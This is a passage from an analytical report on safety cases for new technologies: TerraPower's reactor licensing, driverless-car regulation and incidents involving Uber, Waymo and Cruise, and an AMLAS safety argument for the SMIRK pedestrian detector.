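The most important item is the "core disruptive accident", which TerraPower does not plan to analyse. In a sodium-cooled reactor of this type, melting fuel could move closer together and speed up the chain reaction, and the burst of energy might then force sodium out of the vessel. Earlier designers allowed for this, but TerraPower intends to show in its operating licence application that such an accident is too unlikely to consider. The company points to the reactor's two different ways of shutting down and to its metal fuel, which stores less energy than the oxide fuel in many earlier designs and is less likely to cause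 a power surge if it melts.

The largest average dose among TerraPower's 83 sequences is 46 rem, and it comes from handling used fuel, not from the running reactor. That would be reassuring if the company had already shown that the omitted core disruptive accident could not happen.

The committee also noticed an assumption that only one control rod would ever withdraw by mistake. An interlock prevents several rods from withdrawing together, but TerraPower had not classed the interlock as safety-related. The company agreed to reconsider this. The committee questioned the assumption before construction began, whereas the 787's reviewers had missed a similar one about the aircraft's battery.

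There are also gaps in the evidence. If the pumps stop, the natural movement of sodium and air is supposed to cool the reactor, but TerraPower has not yet validated its models of that movement. Debris might also block the long air passages. The preliminary safety report does not discuss the uncertainties in some of the most complicated calculations. The risk totals leave out earthquakes and other hazards from outside the plant, according to the NRC's draft *Integrated Evaluations*. TerraPower has to add these before it can get an operating licence.

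Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the design is dangerous. In Beyond Nuclear's *NRC buckles to White House and licenses dangerous TerraPower reactor*, he objects to its potential for "rapid power excursions" and to "the lack of a real containment". The Advisory Committee replies that the net effect of the fuel and coolant heating up is to reduce the core's power. It also finds that the planned barriers resemble earlier containments in many ways, although they may leak more and some parts have a lower safety class. It expects the overall design to be less risky than earlier sodium-cooled reactors.

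The disagreement is partly about what to compare the reactor with. Lyman says it has major safety flaws compared with conventional reactors, whereas the committee compares it with older reactors of the same kind, so both could be right. A developer who argues that a new design improves on its predecessors has not shown that it is as safe as the water-cooled plant someone might build instead.

### Frequencies that nobody can observe

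The method also depends on frequencies far too low to measure directly. TerraPower would need about 5.7 million years of operation without the 46-rem sequence to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that it happens no more often than the company estimates. Engineers instead multiply the estimated frequency of the first failure by the chances that later protections fail. They have few records for estimating either in a new kind of reactor.

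TerraPower acknowledges this uncertainty by putting the frequency of the 46-rem sequence between 7 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, so the top of the range is about 270 times the bottom. The conclusion would hold despite a fairly large error. If the casing performed badly ten times as often as estimated, the target dose would fall to about 165 rem, still well above 46. The sequence would exceed its target only if the frequency were more than 70 times the estimate. That margin is comfortable by most standards, although the 787's battery appears to have failed about 400 times as often as Boeing claimed.

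Small errors in estimated frequency matter more at the cutoff for rare sequences. NEI 18-04 sets it at 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, and the 46-rem sequence is just above that. TerraPower used average frequencies to decide which rare sequences to include, while the NRC guidance uses the upper end of each range. With TerraPower's approach, an estimate 5% lower would have taken this sequence off the list. The casing would have stayed in the top class because the more frequent sequence also requires it, but the class of other equipment might depend on a single sequence.

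The NRC warns against treating the frequency cutoff as a hard boundary, and developers must still check rarer sequences for sudden jumps in severity. The Advisory Committee found that TerraPower's standard for judging them was unclear. The company then promised to evaluate any sequence with a pessimistically estimated frequency of at least 10⁻⁷ a year, and any that would cause a dose above 1,000 rem, however rare. The second promise is more useful where frequencies are uncertain, because a developer cannot avoid it by estimating a lower frequency.

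### Part 53 and the pressure for speed

Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction* (2026), the agency published the resulting rule, 10 CFR Part 53, on 30 March 2026. The rule took effect on 29 April and lets designers use risk analyses to work out many of their own safety requirements. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) expects that developers of gas-cooled and molten salt reactors will no longer need numerous exemptions.

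Developers can choose Part 53 or either of the two older sets of rules, Parts 50 and 52. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53 as less prescriptive than the older rules. TerraPower got its permit under Part 50, with the help of the NEI guides, so its case shows that the NRC could approve an unfamiliar design before Part 53 existed, but not how well Part 53 works.

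The government has also pushed the NRC to decide faster. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, set an 18-month deadline for reviews. The NRC had planned to finish the TerraPower review in August 2026, but its staff finished nine months early. In *NRC's Rushed Approval of Bill Gates' Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor*, the Union of Concerned Scientists blames the early finish on pressure from Congress and the White House. In a paper for the commissioners, the NRC's staff attribute it to a commitment to "safety, regulatory excellence, and timely decision-making".

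The staff found the skipped step and the unclassified interlocks, and the Advisory Committee supported the permit after its own review, so the early finish doesn't prove that the review was careless. But much of the hardest work is left to the operating licence review, and by then TerraPower will have spent heavily on a plant that would be expensive to change. The reviewers may also have less outside help, because the same executive order requires the Advisory Committee to cut its work to the minimum necessary, according to PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Slimmed-Down Nuclear Plant Safety Review* (2025).

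In spring 2026 the NRC proposed another shortcut, for reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised. According to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, developers applying for a commercial licence could, in certain circumstances, rely on those departments' approvals and tests. Test results would be valuable because new designs have so few. An earlier approval is weaker evidence than a test result, particularly when it comes from the Department of Energy, which funds some of the reactors it wants built, including TerraPower's.

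## Driverless vehicles: safety cases before and after deployment

TerraPower needs one licence to build its reactor and another to run it, but an American carmaker needs no similar licence before it sells a vehicle. The carmaker itself certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall if they turn out to be dangerous. This works only if the standards cover whatever makes a vehicle dangerous, and they don't cover how a driverless car drives.

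### Standards that assume a driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes US vehicle safety standards. Its *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 of them apply to new designs, particularly automated vehicles. Some were written for vehicles with a person sitting at the controls. The standards for lighting, wipers, defrosters and the gear-shift interlock all refer to the driver's position, and their tests involve working the controls by hand (NHTSA, 2026), which a tester cannot do in a robotaxi with no manual controls.

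Such problems are fairly easy to fix. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless vehicles but keeping the same braking performance requirements, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports. The harder problem is that no vehicle standard covers what a car should do when a child runs into the road. Governments left that to the driver, whom they tested and licensed separately. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) noted in May that the United States still had no federal safety rule for automated driving.

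### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and at each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It did not label her a pedestrian because Uber had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but then waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had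 added to prevent braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager responsible for assessing risks. It had recently cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. Managers could check recordings of the operators at work but rarely did. Arizona had not asked Uber to explain how it would test safely, so no official had reviewed any of this.

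Uber was in effect claiming that one person, watching a machine that seldom failed, would react in time when it did. The company did not have to write that claim down or find evidence for it. If it had, a reviewer would probably have objected, since psychologists had known for decades that people pay less attention to automation as they come to trust it. But a company with no safety manager might have written a poor safety case anyway.

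After the crash, Uber's self-driving division published a framework for a safety case. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, bought the division in 2021 and published its own version later that year. Aurora's framework begins with the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads and divides it into five subclaims: the vehicle drives safely when everything works, it stays safe when a part fails, the company finds and corrects problems, the vehicle withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and the company can be trusted.

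In spring 2025 Aurora began running trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston. Texas did not then require a permit, so the state had no power to refuse. Within weeks Paccar, which makes the trucks, asked for a person in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, although it said that its safety case did not depend on one.

### UL 4600: a list of things to argue about

In April 2020, two years after the Tempe crash, the standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It lists topics that the developer's argument must address, but doesn't specify which sensors a car needs, how many miles it must drive or how much risk is acceptable. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, describe its approach as "Have you considered this?" They work for Edge Case Research, a consultancy that helped to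 write the standard and has an interest in its success.

The UL 4600 standard lists things a developer has to consider, such as how the car will cope with unusual road users, worn sensors, software updates and misuse. The developer may answer that a hazard doesn't arise, perhaps because the car will never drive in snow, but has to give a reason. An independent assessor then checks the argument. The list makes it harder to overlook a hazard that somebody else in the field has already thought of. It can't include hazards that nobody has thought of, so the standard also requires monitoring after the car enters service.

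The monitoring uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim may be false. They differ from evidence, which supports a claim and is usually gathered before an assessment. Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and traffic violations, from leading ones, such as the rate at which the software fails to detect objects. Leading indicators can be measured earlier, even in simulation, but somebody has to show that they predict crashes.

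Casting doubt on a claim usually takes far less data than supporting it. Suppose a safety case claims that the car illegally passes a stopped school bus at most once in 100,000 encounters. The developer would need about 300,000 encounters without a failure to support this with 95% confidence. But two failures in the first 1,000 encounters would cast serious doubt on the claim, because the chance of two or more would be only about 1 in 20,000 if the claim were true.

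Wagner and Carlan say that when an indicator fails, the developer may have to ground the fleet until it has found the cause and corrected either the car or the argument. They also warn developers against setting low standards at launch on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs, and against using the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse to neglect ordinary engineering.

Even so, they accept that a company will have to put cars on the road before it can be confident about crash rates. Their framework requires good reason to expect a low risk, not conclusive proof, and relies on monitoring after deployment for the remaining evidence. Pedestrians who never agreed to take part therefore share the risk while the company gathers that evidence.

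### Waymo's argument, from top claim to evidence

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, has published more of its reasoning than most developers. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, sets out the company's approach.

The top claim of the safety case is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo supports this claim by dividing the hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from faulty hardware or software. Behavioural hazards arise when every part works as designed but the car still drives badly, as Uber's did. Operational hazards arise from running a fleet, for instance when a stopped robotaxi blocks a fire engine. The claim that the software can recognise a pedestrian needs its own detailed argument, because engineers train that part on examples.

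*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), a later paper by Favarò and colleagues, lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases new software. The criteria include cybersecurity, obedience to traffic laws, interactions with vulnerable road users and the predicted risk of collisions.

One of Waymo's twelve acceptance criteria concerns avoiding collisions when somebody else creates the danger. Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is sober and always has their eyes on the conflict. The model outperforms most real drivers, who are sometimes tired or looking at their phones. Engineers run both through the same simulated scenarios, taken from human crashes, Waymo's own driving and experts' suggestions. The software must do at least as well as the model at avoiding crashes and preventing serious injuries.

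Some of the evidence comes from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Scanlon and other Waymo engineers reconstructed them and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. When the software replaced the driver who had caused the crash, the crash never happened. This is less impressive than it sounds, since many of those drivers had been speeding or ignoring signals. The more demanding test put the software in the other car:

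| Driver in the other car | Crashes prevented | Reduction in serious-injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software | 75% | 93% |
| Model of an attentive human | 62.5% | 84% |

The software prevented more crashes than the human model, but the difference was only one crash in eight, from a small set of crashes in one suburb. Reconstructions of human crashes also cover situations in which people fail, while a computer may fail in others, such as a construction site with confusing cones that a person would easily drive past. Waymo built the human model, chose the scenarios and decided whether the results were good enough. Outsiders can follow the whole argument but cannot repeat the tests.

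### Why test drives cannot settle it

A developer might hope to avoid these arguments by driving test cars until their safety was obvious. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far the cars would have to go. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With miles in place of trials, the failure-free trials formula gives 3.0 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour:

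| What the developer wants to show | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, with no deaths in testing | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Injury rate no higher than for human drivers, with no injuries in testing | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| The actual death rate, to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

One death during the test would raise the first figure to about 435 million miles, even if another driver had caused it. The developer would also have to keep the software unchanged for twelve years, or argue that no update had made it worse.

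Injury rates take much less driving to measure than death rates, because road injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. A developer can therefore learn about injuries from a modest fleet, but needs a large one to learn about deaths, and by then the cars are already in service. Expanding the fleet gradually helps, as Rushby describes for new aircraft, but somebody still needs a reason to allow the first cars without drivers.

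### Crash records from driverless service

Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough to allow a proper comparison with human drivers on injuries. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, published one in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, titled *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. It covers driving with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They estimated human drivers' crash rates in the same areas from police records, and adjusted for the streets where Waymo drove most and for unreported crashes.

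| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% lower |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 96% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is 39% to 99%, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. Kusano and colleagues examined eleven types of crash and found none significantly more common for Waymo. The company's later figures, for 96 million miles to June 2025, show 91% fewer serious crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes overall.

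Insurance records support the same conclusion. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, studied liability claims across 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. They found 2 bodily injury claims, compared with 26 expected from human drivers, and 9 property damage claims, compared with 78 expected. Claims depend less on police reports and more on who was at fault. However, Waymo employees helped to write this paper too, and no outside team has the company's detailed mileage data.

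The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the average American rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even zero deaths would prove little. The comparison also covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo was not yet carrying the public on freeways.

By July 2026 Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. These failures don't cancel the safety benefit on city streets, but a low average crash rate can hide a false claim about a specific danger, particularly when the danger is rare and nobody has yet been hurt. Counting failures to stop for school buses would have revealed that problem sooner than counting injuries.

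### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

All of this assumes that the developer tells the reviewers what happened. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran a rival robotaxi service in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car followed its procedure for minor collisions and pulled over to the kerb. It dragged the woman about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

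The initial impact was hard to avoid, but the car's subsequent move to pull over resulted from a gap in its safety argument. Pulling over is generally safer than stopping in traffic, unless someone is under the car. Cruise needed either evidence that the car could detect a person underneath it or a rule that it should remain stopped after hitting someone.

The next day Cruise staff met officials of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the company's permits. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise and General Motors, reported in 2024 that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody described it at the meeting. Staff had planned to let a video "speak for itself", and a poor internet connection interrupted the video. The firm blamed the omission on bad judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that the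 company's leaders had intended to deceive anyone.

The DMV said it learned of the second movement from another government agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had given federal investigators a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

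A safety case offers little protection against this kind of conduct. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case also left out known hazards. Indicators also offer little protection if the company that owns the cars compiles them and decides what to report. The DMV could act because it had a second source of information and the power to take the cars off the road. A prescriptive reporting rule also helped, because federal prosecutors could point to a specific report that Cruise had to file accurately.

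### What the law required by late 2026

The broadest new law came from the United Nations forum that sets international vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026 it adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts with much the same content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale, including Japan and European Union members, and it binds those that apply it. The other text, a global technical regulation, is a template that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law.

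Both drafts require a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), which reproduces reports of the forum's meetings, records that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Inside Global Tech explains that the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and report significant safety events once the vehicle is in service.

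Even the definitions are still unsettled. In May an expert from Sentient Futures proposed that "other road users" should include animals. Others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision to a later session.

Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so one country's reviewers can decide for many. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to countries that only receive approved vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the British representative replied that they would apply only to authorities that grant approvals. Sharing approvals makes good use of expert reviewers, who Leveson feared would be too few. But manufacturers can choose where to apply, and if a weak authority accepts a bad safety argument, the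 vehicle could be approved in every participating country.

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". The Act requires a statement of safety principles to explain what "safely" means. The government published a draft in June 2026, which contains ten principles according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Consultation on the draft closed on 9 September. The consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*, left the details of authorisation, including what a developer must submit, to a later consultation.

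The British standard for self-driving vehicles is a careful and competent human driver. The government also promises, in *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), that vehicles will have to do better than the average driver. Waymo's crash figures are good evidence on whether its vehicles beat the average driver, but not on whether they match a careful and competent one, because the human drivers in its comparison include drunk and distracted ones. A vehicle could beat that average and still drive worse than a careful person.

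California went furthest in combining a safety argument with fixed requirements. Under rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying to offer a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and prepare a structured safety case for the hardware, software and operations (California DMV, 2026). Applicants must also submit the safety case (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). Robotaxi companies also need to satisfy the state's utilities commission, whose requirements did not change (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

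The mileage requirement proves little by itself. If a car drives 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that it causes fewer than one injury per 17,000 miles. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, American drivers caused about one injury per 1.3 million miles, so a car with an injury rate nearly 80 times higher could plausibly pass. The test miles can reveal a very bad system, but the safety case has to provide most of the support for the permit.

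The US Congress has considered a much weaker requirement. A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act on 10 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The bill would ban the sale of automated vehicles that lack a safety case, but manufacturers would have to show the safety case to the government only "upon request", as The Trucker reports. An earlier draft let manufacturers certify their own safety cases, according to Smart Cities Dive. The bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles, possibly including California's.

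In written testimony on the draft, Brooks (2026) objected that companies could start a commercial service without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". This is a strong objection, because much of the value of a safety case comes from a reader who can reject it, and under this bill there might be no reader.

| Law | What the developer must provide | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
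| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety case, audited safety management, tests and monitoring | Adopted in June 2026, with entry into force expected in January 2027 |
| UN global technical regulation | Much the same | Adopted in June 2026, but binding only where a country writes it into law |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | A vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally | Passed in 2024; consultation on draft safety principles closed in September 2026 |
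| California's DMV rules | Safety case and a minimum test mileage in each phase | Adopted in April 2026, with some provisions phased in |

An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gave the January date for the UN regulation and said that a few manufacturers were already waiting to apply.

### A bridge to rules, or the rule itself?

Goal-based safety arguments have so far become part of the law on driverless cars, although their defenders often present them as a way to manage until a field has enough experience to write rules. Waymo and Aurora wrote safety cases before the UN regulation and California's rules made them compulsory, and neither set of rules specifies how a car must decide when to brake.

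Experience has produced some prescriptive rules, mostly about narrow problems that appeared on the road. In California, a company must now answer a call from firefighters or police within 30 seconds. If officials close off an emergency area, it must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. These provisions have applied since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). A regulator can easily check response times, and doesn't need to understand machine learning to see why a fire engine has to get through.

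Some governments want to go further and test the driving itself. China has drafted a mandatory national standard that covers the core of the UN template and adds uniform test scenarios. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that the standard was awaiting approval in June. In the United States, NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. He hopes to finish the work before President Trump's term ends.

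Such tests would present every developer with the same school bus, and a regulator with few experts could still fail a car that drove past it. But developers might tune their software to the published scenarios, so that a car handles the test bus well and a slightly different one badly. A human learner who stops for one bus has probably understood the rule about buses, so an examiner can learn a good deal about a person from a short driving test, but much less about software. A regulator could vary the scenarios and keep some secret, but would still need the developer to explain why good results on a few hundred tests should carry over to millions of miles of road.

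## A pedestrian detector: arguing for a machine-learning component

A short driving test reveals little about software, partly because engineers don't write the rules a modern car uses to recognise people. They show a program thousands of labelled images, and the program adjusts its settings until its answers match the labels. The developer then has to argue that the program will also recognise people who were not in those images. Developers rarely publish such an argument in full, but a Swedish team did for a pedestrian detector called SMIRK, so outsiders can check each step.

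### Why tracing requirements to code fails

Older software standards expect a developer to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. At Sizewell B, analysts could work out a formula for each output and compare it with the specification.

SMIRK's detector consists mainly of about 7.5 million numbers set during training. An analyst could in principle write out the formula they define, but couldn't check it against a specification, because nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like. The analyst also couldn't identify which numbers carry out a requirement to recognise children. The detector can miss a child even when no part has broken and no programmer has made a mistake. The car industry's older standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, so it doesn't fully cover this kind of failure.

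A newer standard, ISO 21448, does cover it. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, deal with those they find, and argue that hardly any remain. But Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that the standard gives no numerical test for whether few enough remain. They also describe a "semantic gap" between what people want from a system and what they manage to specify. A human driver can fill much of that gap by understanding the situation, but a trained model cannot be relied on to do so.

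### AMLAS in six stages

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, provides a method for building the missing argument. It divides the work into six stages, each with a template for its part of the safety case.

| Stage | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet |
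| Requirements | That measurable targets for the component capture those safety requirements |
| Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| Learning | That the type of model and its settings are suitable, and that it passes the developers' own tests |
| Verification | That it also passes independent tests on data the developers have not seen |
| Deployment | That it works inside the whole system, and that the system copes with its mistakes |

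The second stage is harder than it looks because an accurate model can still be unsafe. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph or as 70 mph is one error either way, but reading it as 70 mph could kill someone. Developers often leave requirements implicit in the training data, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that this works badly for rare events such as accidents. The data can also be lopsided. In one of their examples, 93.6% of the patients whose records trained a model to detect kidney failure were men.

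AMLAS covers only learned components, and mainly those that stop learning before they enter service. It assumes that engineers have already worked out the right safety requirements for the whole system. A safety case for the whole vehicle, such as the one UL 4600 requires, has to support that assumption.

### SMIRK's empty road

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking function. Their two-year project brought together a research institute and several engineering companies. SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle, so no regulator had to approve it. The paper's reviewers were the only outsiders who could reject the safety case.

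When the simulated radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, SMIRK examines the latest camera image. If it recognises a pedestrian and the image passes two further checks, it brakes as hard as possible. The driver remains responsible for everything else.

The team chose very easy operating conditions. The car travels at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and open green fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright, and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

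The SMIRK system must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do almost nothing if it brakes without cause, which the team calls "ghost braking". The team therefore required the learned component to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar warns of a collision, and to reject images unlike those used in training.

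The team then turned these requirements into numbers. For example, the component must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. The 93% comes from a worked example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues say they validated it for SMIRK in a feasibility study and in system tests, but showing that a system can reach 93% doesn't establish that 93% is safe enough. Rushby hoped that shared templates would spread well-examined reasoning, but here the team also adopted a number that the template's writers had offered only as an illustration.

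### Eight people and five shapes

All the images came from the simulator. Its catalogue had eight suitable human figures, and the team ran each through 616 scenarios, varying speed, direction and distance. The team also sent five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, across the road to check that SMIRK would not brake for them.

The developers trained the model on three of the human figures, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. They kept two more for their own tests. Engineers from another company in the project, who had no part in developing the model, tested it on the remaining three: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Using separate figures made this a much better test than holding back some pictures of the figures used in training.

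Most of the 208,884 images in the verification set show the same three figures, often a tenth of a second apart. For the claim that the car stops for people whatever they look like, the sample size is therefore closer to three. Even if those figures were a random sample of pedestrians, three successes would rule out only failure rates above 63%, with 95% confidence.

### What the tests found

SMIRK's detector draws a box around each person it finds. A detection counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. A box with less overlap counts as a false detection, even if it contains a real child and braking would be right.

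To avoid ghost braking, the team added a filter that rejects unfamiliar images. The filter is a second learned model, which compresses the part of the image around the detected figure into 1,024 numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Because it learned from the training images, it should rebuild similar images well and strange ones badly. The error is:

E = (1/N) × Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of values that make up the image, xᵢ is each original value and yᵢ is its rebuilt version. If E is above 0.004, the filter rejects the image and SMIRK does not brake.

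The independent tests gave these results:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detection rates are out of date, but the reasoning about them still applies. Without the filter, SMIRK made twice as many false detections as its requirements allowed. Borg and colleagues report that, with the filter, it met every requirement in the independent tests.

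The last row of the table casts doubt on that conclusion. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image runs, SMIRK must not miss a pedestrian more than once, so at most 1% of runs may fail. The results use a limit of 3% instead. SMIRK's failure rate of 2.3% is within that limit but exceeds the 1% allowed by the requirement.

The team also tested the whole braking system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen to represent 2,430 combinations of conditions. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK did not brake for any of the plain shapes, and it passed a second round in which the team varied the numbers in the scenarios by up to 10%.

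### The construction worker

The filter removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but caused SMIRK to miss pedestrians in 2,762 more images, or about nine for each false detection it removed. All the extra misses were within 50 metres.

Borg and colleagues publish separate results for men, women and children. The only man in the verification set was the construction worker, who accounts for 2,546 (92%) of the extra misses. Nobody in the training images was dressed like him, and the filter treated him as something that did not belong on the road, although the operating conditions explicitly include road workers.

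The verification set contains about 87,000 pedestrian images within 50 metres. A third of them show the child, so the worker probably appears in another third, about 29,000. If so, the filter made SMIRK miss him in nearly 9% of images at that range, which is above the 7% limit for pedestrians in general. The team looked more closely at children, whom it called the most troublesome group, and found that SMIRK comfortably met the limits for them, but it did not do the same for the worker. The average of 3.2% does not show this problem, much as Waymo's low average crash rate did not show its trouble with school buses.

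Once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it, whatever later images show. The team adopted this policy because only one object appears in each scenario. But a single bad image can then leave a person unprotected, even though another image a tenth of a second later might have corrected the mistake. The danger is greatest below about 45 km/h, because at those speeds a four-second warning comes when the pedestrian is less than 50 metres away.

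The worker appeared in eight of the system tests, counting variations, and SMIRK braked each time. This is weak evidence of reliability, because if SMIRK failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters, it would still pass eight tests in a row nearly half the time.

The filter is easier to defend if an attentive driver is ready to brake. Uber made a similar trade-off in Tempe when it delayed braking to avoid false alarms, but its operator was looking at her phone. In a car with no driver, someone would have to argue separately that it is safe to ignore whatever the filter rejects.

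### From test images to the road

For a real car, the most important claim in such a safety case would be that the tests represent the conditions in which the car will operate. AMLAS includes this claim in its verification template as G5.6 but says that the guidance does not develop it further. Hawkins and colleagues do require developers who use a simulator at the deployment stage to show that it represents the real environment, but they leave the method to the developer.

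Borg and colleagues support the claim by citing their verification log. There they explain how they chose and scored the tests, but not why the test platform resembles the one SMIRK will run on. The omission does no harm for SMIRK, because it runs in the same simulator that produced the tests. But if someone put SMIRK in a real car, every test result would depend on the unsupported claim that the two platforms are similar.

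Suppose a share u of the pedestrian images on a real road differ from the test images in some way that matters. The overall miss rate is then:

M = (1 − u) × a + u × b

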